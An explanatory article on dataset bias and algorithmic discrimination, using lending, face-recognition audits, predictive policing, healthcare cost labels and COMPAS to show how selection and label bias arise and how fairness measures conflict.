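# Dataset bias and algorithmic discrimination: how training data become skewed and how to describe the skew precisely

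## What dataset bias and algorithmic discrimination mean

Dataset bias is a systematic departure of a dataset from a stated standard, such as the real population or the outcome that someone wants to predict, where the departure differs between groups of people. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when decisions that a computer model makes or informs wrongfully or unlawfully disadvantage members of a group. The two often occur together, because banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use models built from records of past cases, and a skew in the records can pass into the decisions. Dataset bias is a property of data, which anyone can measure after naming the standard. Discrimination is a wrong to people that can occur even when the dataset is faultless, and a poor dataset does not always lead to it.

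### How a lending model learns from records

A bank that wants a model to help decide who gets a loan might start with its records of past loans. Each record contains features, which are facts the bank had when the person applied (income, existing debts, years in the current job), and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict. Here the label records whether the borrower repaid. It stands in for the true outcome, which is what actually happened, and may differ from it if the bank's files are wrong.

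A learning algorithm then looks for a formula that turns the features into a good guess at the label. In a simple case, the formula is a weighted sum. It adds a certain amount for each thousand dollars of income, subtracts another for each thousand dollars of debt, and converts the total into a probability of repayment. These amounts are the weights. During training, the algorithm compares the formula's guesses with the labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error, and repeats this many times. The finished formula is the model. Computer scientists call this procedure supervised learning because the labels serve roughly the same purpose as a teacher's corrections.

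Before training, the bank sets aside some of its records, perhaps a fifth, and later tests the model on them. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it does not catch a fault in the records themselves, because the test records come from the same files as the training records. If the bank's staff habitually recorded late payers from one neighbourhood as defaulters, a model that reproduces the habit will score well on the test.

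The model outputs a probability, but the bank needs a yes or a no. The bank therefore picks a threshold, say 50 percent, and lends to everyone above it. The data don't determine this threshold, so a cautious lender and a generous one can use the same model and refuse very different sets of applicants.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, distinguish between the dataset, the learning algorithm and the model, and observe that "algorithmic bias" nearly always refers to bias in the model. They also point out that practically every learning algorithm produces a model that partly mirrors the statistics of its data. This mirroring makes the model useful, but it is also how a skew in the data enters the model.

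### Why "biased" needs a standard

Statisticians use the word "bias" without implying blame. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up more often, so the sample's average height is too high, but nobody has suffered an injustice. Machine-learning researchers also use the term "inductive bias" neutrally, for a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others, which every method needs in order to generalise from examples.

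Fazelpour and Danks define bias as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, which covers both the neutral and the moral senses of the word. The standard can be statistical or moral, so a model can be statistically unbiased and still morally biased. The same model can also be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because the students and the purpose differ.

Whether the bank's files are biased depends on the standard they are compared with. Suppose that three in ten of the city's residents belong to a minority group but only one in ten of the bank's past borrowers did. The dataset is then biased compared with the population the model will serve, a problem called underrepresentation. Now suppose the shares match, but staff recorded a default after one missed payment for minority borrowers and after three for everyone else. The data include the right mix of people, but the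 labels are biased compared with the true outcomes. Finally, suppose the shares match and staff recorded everything correctly, but minority borrowers really did default more often because employers had kept them out of steady jobs. The files are then accurate, and are biased only compared with the records a just society would have produced.

Fazelpour and Danks make the same distinction between an unjust world and faulty measurement, using the example of a model that predicts student success. If racism at a university holds some students back, accurate records will show them succeeding less often, and the model will predict the same pattern. If teachers' informal judgements form part of the measure of success, the records can show a difference between two students who performed equally well. Collecting more records of the same kind would fix neither problem. A dataset altered to resemble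 a just world no longer describes repayment or exam results in the present one, so two people who ask for "unbiased data" may want incompatible things.

### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the field its best-known taxonomy, which sorts biases by origin. They call a computer system biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome does not count, and neither does a single unfair accident.

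- Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who build the system, and usually predates it.
- Technical bias arises from the machinery and the design. Examples are a screen too small to show every option, a badly used random-number generator, or a crude formula for an ambiguous concept.
- Emergent bias appears in use, when the users turn out to have other abilities or values than the designers expected, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

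Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University in Ontario, finds this a good start but too coarse, and tests it on Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects jolts during car rides and reports their location to help a city decide which roads to repair. Smartphones are more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so more reports come from there and more repairs are made there. Phones were unequally distributed before the app existed, which would make the bias preexisting. The app also depends on hardware that only some phones have, which sounds technical, and its designers misjudged what users would own, which sounds emergent. All three labels fit, but they don't help much in deciding what to do.

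Stinson instead proposes two separate questions. The first is where in the system the bias is located, which could be in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model, or its use. The second is who, if anyone, is responsible. The answers range from intent (a politician draws electoral districts to disenfranchise some voters) through recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) and negligence (missing a risk one should have seen) to cases where a system of institutions produced the result and no individual is at fault. Answering one question does not settle the other, because careful people can produce a biased dataset and programmers with good intentions can build a biased model.

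This distinction helps clarify a dispute that split AI researchers in June 2020. A team at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. It generates a new face that would look the same as the input once blurred, rather than recovering the original, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the underlying network had trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges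 on AI Bias* (2020).

LeCun replied that he had meant only this one system. In a longer answer, reproduced in the online magazine The Gradient, he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and the deployment. He argued that data were still the primary source in modern systems because current networks learn features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design features by hand and write their assumptions into them. As a remedy, he suggested showing the network every category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn, another researcher, pointed out that this is itself an algorithmic choice.

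The evidence on PULSE mostly favours LeCun. Synced quotes a study by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6 percent of artificially generated faces looked white and 10.1 percent Black, and the Duke team acknowledged that the generator behind PULSE produces white faces much more often than others. The newsletter item *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when the team retrained on a more diverse dataset, accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent. Better data therefore helped considerably, though errors remained.

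The claim is weaker as a general rule. Stinson describes a demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues with k-means, a standard method that divides data points into a chosen number of clusters and places a centre in each to keep points close to their centres overall. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some distance away, k-means with two clusters can put both centres inside the large group, because that reduces the total distance most. The small group is then far from either centre, even though nothing is wrong with the data. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective, each group got a centre.

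An algorithm can disadvantage a group without using machine learning. In 2020, Toronto school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay. Stinson thinks it is a grey area whether the boards should have foreseen the result.

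The title of Stinson's paper comes from a third case, a chant by British students in 2020. The pandemic had cancelled their final exams, and a model had adjusted the grades their teachers gave them. Pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average, while pupils at state schools in poor areas lost. The model tied each pupil's grade so closely to the school's past results that nobody could receive the top grade at a school where nobody had received it before. Whether that fault lies in the algorithm's design or in the finished model is debatable, but it is hard to attribute it to the exam records, which covered every school.

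Gebru's objection also went beyond where bias enters a system. In a talk that year, she said that many people now accepted the need for diverse datasets but that their understanding did not extend to social and structural problems. Face recognition is the usual example. Equal accuracy for all groups would remove one complaint, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a newer line of research in which scholars question the technology's use regardless of its accuracy, because it powers surveillance of the poor. LeCun was mainly talking about where bias enters a system, and Gebru about the harms that follow and who is responsible for them. Much of what they said is compatible.

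### Measuring differences between groups

Researchers have proposed many numerical tests of whether a model treats groups equally. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration are enough for most purposes, and an invented example can define all three. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a score of either 80 or 20 percent, which is its estimate of the chance that they will repay, and the bank lends to those who score 80. Suppose also that someone knows which of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank does not.

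| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Score 80 percent: approved | 50 | 20 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 40 | 16 |
| Score 20 percent: refused | 50 | 80 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 10 | 16 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) calls this statistical parity. In its example, if four in five applicants from the advantaged group get a mortgage, four in five from the protected group should too. Here the bank approves 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, so the model fails to meet demographic parity.

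Equal opportunity requires groups to have equal rates of favourable decisions among people whose true outcome is positive, here those who would repay. Group A has 50 such people, of whom 40 (80 percent) get loans. Group B has 32, of whom 16 (50 percent) get loans. The model fails this criterion too, because a reliable borrower in group B is much less likely to get a loan than one in group A.

A model is calibrated if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes this definition from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Of the people with a score of 80 percent, 40 out of 50 repay in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B, which is 80 percent in both groups. Of those with a score of 20 percent, 10 out of 50 repay in group A and 16 out of 80 in group B, which is 20 percent in both,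 so the model is calibrated.

The bank can therefore call its model fair and a critic can call it unfair, with both reading the table correctly. Fairness measures can conflict when groups repay at different rates, as they do here (50 and 32 percent). Hedden considers calibration necessary for fairness because without it, the same score would be different evidence about different people. Other philosophers focus on errors and ask whether the decision-maker cares equally about mistakes that hurt each group.

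The measures also need different information. Demographic parity needs only the decisions and each person's group. Equal opportunity and calibration need true outcomes, but an auditor normally has to use labels in their place. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, the audit will be wrong too, and may make the model look fairer than it is. Demographic parity and equal opportunity also depend on the threshold. If the bank lowered it to 10 percent, everyone would get a loan and both measures would be satisfied, even though the scores had stayed the same.

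### Discrimination in law

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is the use of an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

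A biased dataset need not produce either. The bank with too few minority borrowers in its files may still score minority applicants accurately if income and debt predict repayment equally well for everyone. It may also correct the skew before lending, or the skew may not affect any decision. Ferrer and colleagues consider a model that favours young job applicants and argue that it discriminates only if the context gives no good reason to hire more young people, which a ratio of young to old hires cannot show. They do mention that American regulators treat a selection rate for the protected group below four fifths of the other group's rate as a first sign of possible discrimination in employment. If the table had been about hiring, group B's rate would have been two fifths of group A's, which is below that threshold.

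Whether disparate impact is unlawful depends on the country and the statute, and the rules for American lenders changed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the Act, the country's main law against credit discrimination, does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau reasons that the Act has no language about effects, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. Its earlier regulation had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s that supported them. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns lenders that they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued to overturn the change. Rouzer (2026)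 announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, on behalf of the consumer group that represents them alongside the Legal Defense Fund.

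## Which people and outcomes get into the data

Selection bias arises when some people or outcomes are more likely than others to enter the data. A dataset can have it even if every record is correct. Sometimes nobody collected data on certain people. In other cases, the people are on file but their outcomes are missing because a decision by a loan officer or judge prevented anyone from observing those outcomes.

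### Samples that miss a group

Collections of face photographs can miss people, much as Street Bump missed rough roads in poor neighbourhoods. Researchers gathered most of the large collections from the web and used face-detection software to choose the images. If the software failed more often on some kinds of face, the collection contained fewer of them. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity pictures, was long the standard test of face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the set was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white.

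"Gender Shades" examined commercial software that labels a face as male or female. The study first looked at two public benchmarks, collections of face images used to test such software, and graded one picture of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, dermatologists' six-point scale of skin types. People with the three lighter types made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2 percent of a benchmark called Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of IJB-A.

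Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the benchmark. In April and May 2017 the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product assigned to the wrong sex.

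| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The products were right on between 87.9 and 93.7 percent of all the portraits, and these overall figures show little of the differences between groups. A less balanced benchmark would have hidden them further. If Microsoft's product had the same four error rates on a benchmark with the make-up of IJB-A, its overall error would be about 2 percent instead of 6.3. A company that tested only on such a benchmark could honestly have believed its product was nearly faultless.

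Differences between countries' photographs can't fully explain the result. The African portraits tended to be less sharp and less uniform than the European ones, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of darker women and nobody else. IBM's error rate for darker women was 33.1 percent, and Face++'s was 36.0 percent.

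It is less certain that skewed training data caused the errors, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Stinson attributes the errors to a lack of Black and female faces in the training sets, and traces that lack to the make-up of computer science departments and the location of research opportunities. Buolamwini and Gebru more cautiously suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data. Skin type alone can't explain Face++'s results, because its error rate was lowest for darker-skinned men. Researchers can test the cause directly by removing a group from the training data.

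### What later audits found

All three companies released new versions within seven months. By August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on the same portraits, which the companies had not received. The gap between the best- and worst-classified groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, but IBM still had a gap of 16.7. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that the publicity had an effect, but it is not evidence of whether the three companies added pictures, changed their algorithms or moved a threshold.

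Face recognition is a different task, in which software compares two photographs and scores their similarity. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates varied much less.

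NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page on its continuing tests, gives different causes for false negatives and false positives. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. They become more common when, for example, a picture of a dark-skinned person is under-exposed or nobody adjusts the camera for someone very tall. False positives can differ between groups even when the pictures are good, and one possible reason is underrepresentation in the training images. Adding faces to the training set might therefore reduce false positives but do little about false negatives.

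Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the facial recognition software that British police use to search the Police National Database. At one of the software's lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. The government said it had since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

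Face recognition has become much more accurate, but differences between demographic groups persist. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that they were still present in NIST's September 2026 results. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review from the Federation of American Scientists, treats unbalanced training data as one of several causes. It notes that training sets are so large that even their developers find it hard to know who is in them.

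Some of the harm from facial recognition has little to do with training data. By March 2026, American police had wrongly arrested at least nine people after a mistaken match, most of them Black. The software matched one of them, Christopher Gatlin, to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, which a more balanced training set would not have made reliable. Police had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail.

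### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Collecting more photographs can fill a gap in a face dataset, but missing outcomes are harder to fill in. Even if a bank keeps a file on every applicant, it learns who repays only among those it approved, and a court learns who reoffends only among the defendants it released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The known outcomes are rarely a random sample, because lenders and judges try to pick the people who will do well. Courts also learn about reoffending mostly through arrests, which are a poor measure of crime.

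Suppose that 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical files, with the same income and debts. A loan officer interviews them all but keeps no record of what they say or how they come across. In each group, 40 people make a strong impression, and 36 of them would repay. Another 40 make a fair impression, and 24 of them would repay. The other 20 make a poor impression, and 4 of them would repay. Out of prejudice, the officer lends to people in group A who make a strong or fair impression but only to people in group B who make a strong one.

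| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay if approved | 64 | 64 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 60 | 36 |
| Repayment rate in the bank's records | 75 percent | 90 percent |

Because the officer turned away the worst risks, the records overstate how often people repay. They overstate it more for group B, where the officer was stricter. A model trained on these records, with group membership among its features, would predict a repayment rate of 75 percent for group A and 90 percent for group B, although the true rate is 64 percent in both.

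The missing outcomes also make the prejudice hard to prove. Of the 64 people in each group who would have repaid, the officer approved 60 in group A and 36 in group B, which is a failure of equal opportunity. An auditor can't calculate this from the bank's files, because the other 4 people in group A and 28 in group B never got loans, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid.

### How discrimination can make a model favour its victims

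If the bank used the model to lend to anyone with a predicted repayment rate of at least 80 percent, it would approve everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, call this effect bias reversal. They tested the "folk wisdom" that a model trained on biased decisions must reproduce the bias, and proved that under certain conditions the opposite happens.

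Their main example is police searches. Each person has recorded characteristics X, such as age and the time and place of the stop, and unrecorded characteristics U, such as how the person behaved. R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 otherwise. An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. A prejudiced officer gains an extra amount τ from searching an African American. The officer therefore searches whenever

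E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer can observe. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the officer searches white people whose probability is at least 30 percent and African Americans whose probability is at least 20 percent.

A data scientist then trains a model on the completed searches. The model has X and R but lacks U, so its best prediction for a person is the share of searches that found contraband among people with the same X and R. This share is generally too high for the whole population, because the officer searched people whose behaviour looked suspicious. But as τ rises, the officer also searches African Americans who look less suspicious, and a smaller share of those searches find contraband. The model's predicted risk for African Americans therefore falls or stays the same, while its prediction for white people does not change.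 If τ is as large as c, the officer searches every African American, and the records give the correct average for them.

So if police search everyone above a fixed predicted risk, they will search fewer African Americans the more prejudiced the original officers were. The theorem only compares degrees of prejudice, so it does not prove that the rule is fair, or that it leads to fewer searches of African Americans than of white people. Rambachan and Roth conclude that if the rule is unfair to African Americans when prejudiced officers supplied the data, it would have been even more unfair with data from unprejudiced officers.

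In lending and hiring, prejudice against a group produces fewer records of its members. Those records still make the group look better, because the few who are accepted are better than expected from their files. Likewise, if a lender deliberately set a lower bar for a group, its records would make the group look worse.

An over-optimistic prediction may not help the borrowers it favours. If the bank in the example approves everyone in group B, it will expect 90 of them to repay, but 36 will default. Group B also supplied only half as many records as group A, and the theorem does not account for the random error that comes with small samples.

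Rambachan and Roth assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. In their model, prejudice affects whom officers search but never what they record. If officers fabricated evidence against African Americans or ignored evidence against white people, the labels would be biased too, and the theorem would not apply.

The reversal also fails if the data scientist trains the model to predict something else. If the bank's model predicts the officer's decision, as models for automating hiring often do, the rates are 80 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, so the model copies the prejudice. If the bank instead keeps every applicant in the data and counts the refused ones as people who did not repay, as is common in some medical applications, the rates are 60 and 36 percent, and the model again copies the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth prove the general version of both results. In these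 cases the officer's prejudice changes the labels, whereas in the reversal it only changes who is in the sample.

Several other conditions matter:

- The decision-maker must know something relevant that the records leave out. If the loan officer had relied on the files alone, prejudice would not change the repayment rate among people with identical files.
- The model needs to have group membership as a feature, or other features that reveal it. Without them, the effect can go either way. If the additional African Americans whom officers search have recorded characteristics that are more typical of white people, the searches may mainly change the predictions for white people.
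- The prejudice has to work like an extra cost or benefit. Officers who rely on stereotypes, or who judge one group less accurately, may produce different results. Random errors that affect everyone's assessment in the same way are less of a problem, and the theorem survives them under a condition on how they are distributed.

The economists also ran a simulation with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They used some of the searches of Black and white pedestrians to estimate each person's risk, treating the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information. In the remaining data, they kept the results of half the searches and treated the other half as if they had never happened. They set a lower threshold for African Americans and varied the gap.

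As the bar fell, a model trained on what the remaining searches found placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models trained on the two alternative labels placed more. The simulation confirms that the effect can appear with realistic features and limited data. But the simulated officers follow the theory by design, so the simulation can't show how closely real officers follow it, or whether they recorded their finds honestly.

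### Patrols that produce their own records

Selection can repeat itself when a model's predictions influence which records are collected next. In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find become data for later forecasts. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, adapted its algorithm from earthquake models and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. According to the investigative news site The Markup (2021), the company argued that leaving out race ruled out the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

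Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, because police records alone could not show where drug use occurred. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, than elsewhere.

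The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. Under its forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second run, the researchers assumed that sending extra patrols to a targeted place would increase the crimes police observed there by 20 percent, and fed those additional crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

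Some readers objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study had used a version of the police department's crime reports and that the article had simplified the wording. The Markup points out that the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had made for police. The 20 percent increase was also an assumption, and a national survey may misjudge drug use in one city. The study therefore makes a good case that the loop can happen, but it can't show how strong the loop was in any real police department.

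The Oakland result is consistent with bias reversal, even though extra police attention made an area look worse, because the two cases use different labels. The search data record every search, so a fruitless search lowers the estimated risk. PredPol's algorithm used counts of recorded crimes. A fruitless patrol doesn't change those counts, and an unpatrolled street can look like a street without crime. This resembles counting missing outcomes as zero, which Rambachan and Roth found would pass the bias on.

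A simple model from probability theory, in which the records behave like coloured balls in an urn, makes it possible to calculate how far the loop can go. Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one patrol. Each day the patrol goes to A with probability p, which is A's share of all the crimes on record. It discovers a crime there with probability λ_A, or with probability λ_B if it goes to B. Each discovery adds one record for that neighbourhood. On an average day, then:

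- A gains p × λ_A records.
- B gains (1 − p) × λ_B records.

If the patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either place, nothing corrects an initial skew. With 60 records from A and 40 from B, A gains records one and a half times as fast as B, so its expected share stays at 60 percent. The actual share eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on chance in the early patrols.

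If the probabilities differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose they are 12 percent in A and 10 percent in B, and A and B start with equal numbers of records. A gains records slightly faster, so it gets more patrols, which produce still more records. In the long run, nearly every patrol goes to A. If patrols were proportional to these probabilities, A would get only about 55 percent of them.

Residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. These reports can also be skewed. Lum and Isaac note that people's willingness to report crimes depends partly on how much they trust the police, which varies between communities.

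The proposed correction is to discount discoveries from heavily patrolled places. The police add a crime that the patrol finds in A to the algorithm's data with probability 1 − p, and one that it finds in B with probability p. On an average day, A then gains p(1 − p)λ_A records and B gains p(1 − p)λ_B. Both amounts contain the factor p(1 − p), so new records arrive in proportion to the discovery rates, and A's share moves towards 55 percent whatever the starting records were.

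To use this method, a police department has to know how likely it was to patrol each place. The discovery rates also have to reflect crime equally well in both neighbourhoods. If officers in A record minor offences that officers in B ignore, λ_A will be too high, and the correction will preserve that error.

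## How recorded labels depart from the outcome of interest

A dataset can cover everyone and still mislead, because its labels are measurements, which can be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with height. If someone measures the same person many times with a good ruler, each reading equals the true height plus a small error, and the errors average out. But on dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so even a million profiles would overstate the height difference between the sexes.

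The dating profiles have label bias, which means that label errors are more frequent, or run in a different direction, for one group. Random errors that affect everyone alike are called label noise. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models tolerate label noise fairly well but are sensitive to even modest label bias.

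Nobody can directly observe a patient's need for care, a defendant's risk of committing another crime or the offensiveness of a post. Jacobs and Wallach call these constructs. To train a model to predict one, someone has to choose an observable stand-in as the label, and this can go wrong in several ways. The label may record a different quantity from the one that matters. It may record the right quantity but miss more cases in one group than in another. Or the people who assign the labels may judge groups by different standards.

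### Medical cost as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the programmes most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which is unusual for outsiders.

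The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

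At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was total medical spending. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so accurate predictions of cost understated their health needs relative to those of white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why less money is spent on equally sick Black patients, even though all the patients had insurance. Poorer patients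 have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and some Black patients distrust the health system or receive worse treatment from it.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate the effect on admissions. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any algorithm in advance.

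As a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models, each on a different label. They trained the models on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
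|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 percent | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 percent | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 percent | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, so a health system that mainly wants to save money has a reason to prefer the cost label. Counting chronic conditions can also miss illness, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

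The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The doctors who reviewed the original scores had corrected much less of the excess. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

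### Tests of construct validity

The cost model would have passed the usual test on held-out records, because the held-out labels were costs too. Social scientists separately ask whether a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture, which they call construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
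|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Risk scores that draw on theories of crime probably do |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Medical costs depend on access to care as well as health |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures? | Some teachers get low scores from a formula but excellent reviews from colleagues |
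| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Predicted costs vary with race in ways that health does not explain |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Patients with equal predicted costs are not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded theories about the construct? | Income as a measure of social status fits many findings about health, but not for wealthy students |
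| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker patients miss out on extra care |

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the quality it is meant to measure hasn't changed. A formula based on pupils' test results gave one experienced New York teacher a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Agreement between measures can mislead if they share a flaw. Two scores that both count arrests as crimes will agree with each other even if neither measures crime well. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers who ran such checks could have anticipated harms like those of the cost label. This is plausible, but their main examples are failures that others had already exposed, so it is less clear how many failures the checks would catch in advance.

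### Rearrest as a label for reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from one to ten for their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated. Much of the large technical literature that followed used ProPublica's data and treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. But as Jacobs and Wallach point out, the COMPAS documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

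Suppose courts release 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 40 in each group commit another crime. Police arrest 20 of the 40 in group A but 10 of the 40 in group B, and arrest nobody by mistake. A model that predicts these arrests correctly will give group A an average risk of 20 percent and group B 10 percent, although 40 percent of each group reoffended. An auditor who compares the predictions with the arrests will find no error.

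*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of rearrest. If police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood heavily, the defendant's address helps predict arrest, but it may wrongly suggest that the defendant is more likely to commit a crime.

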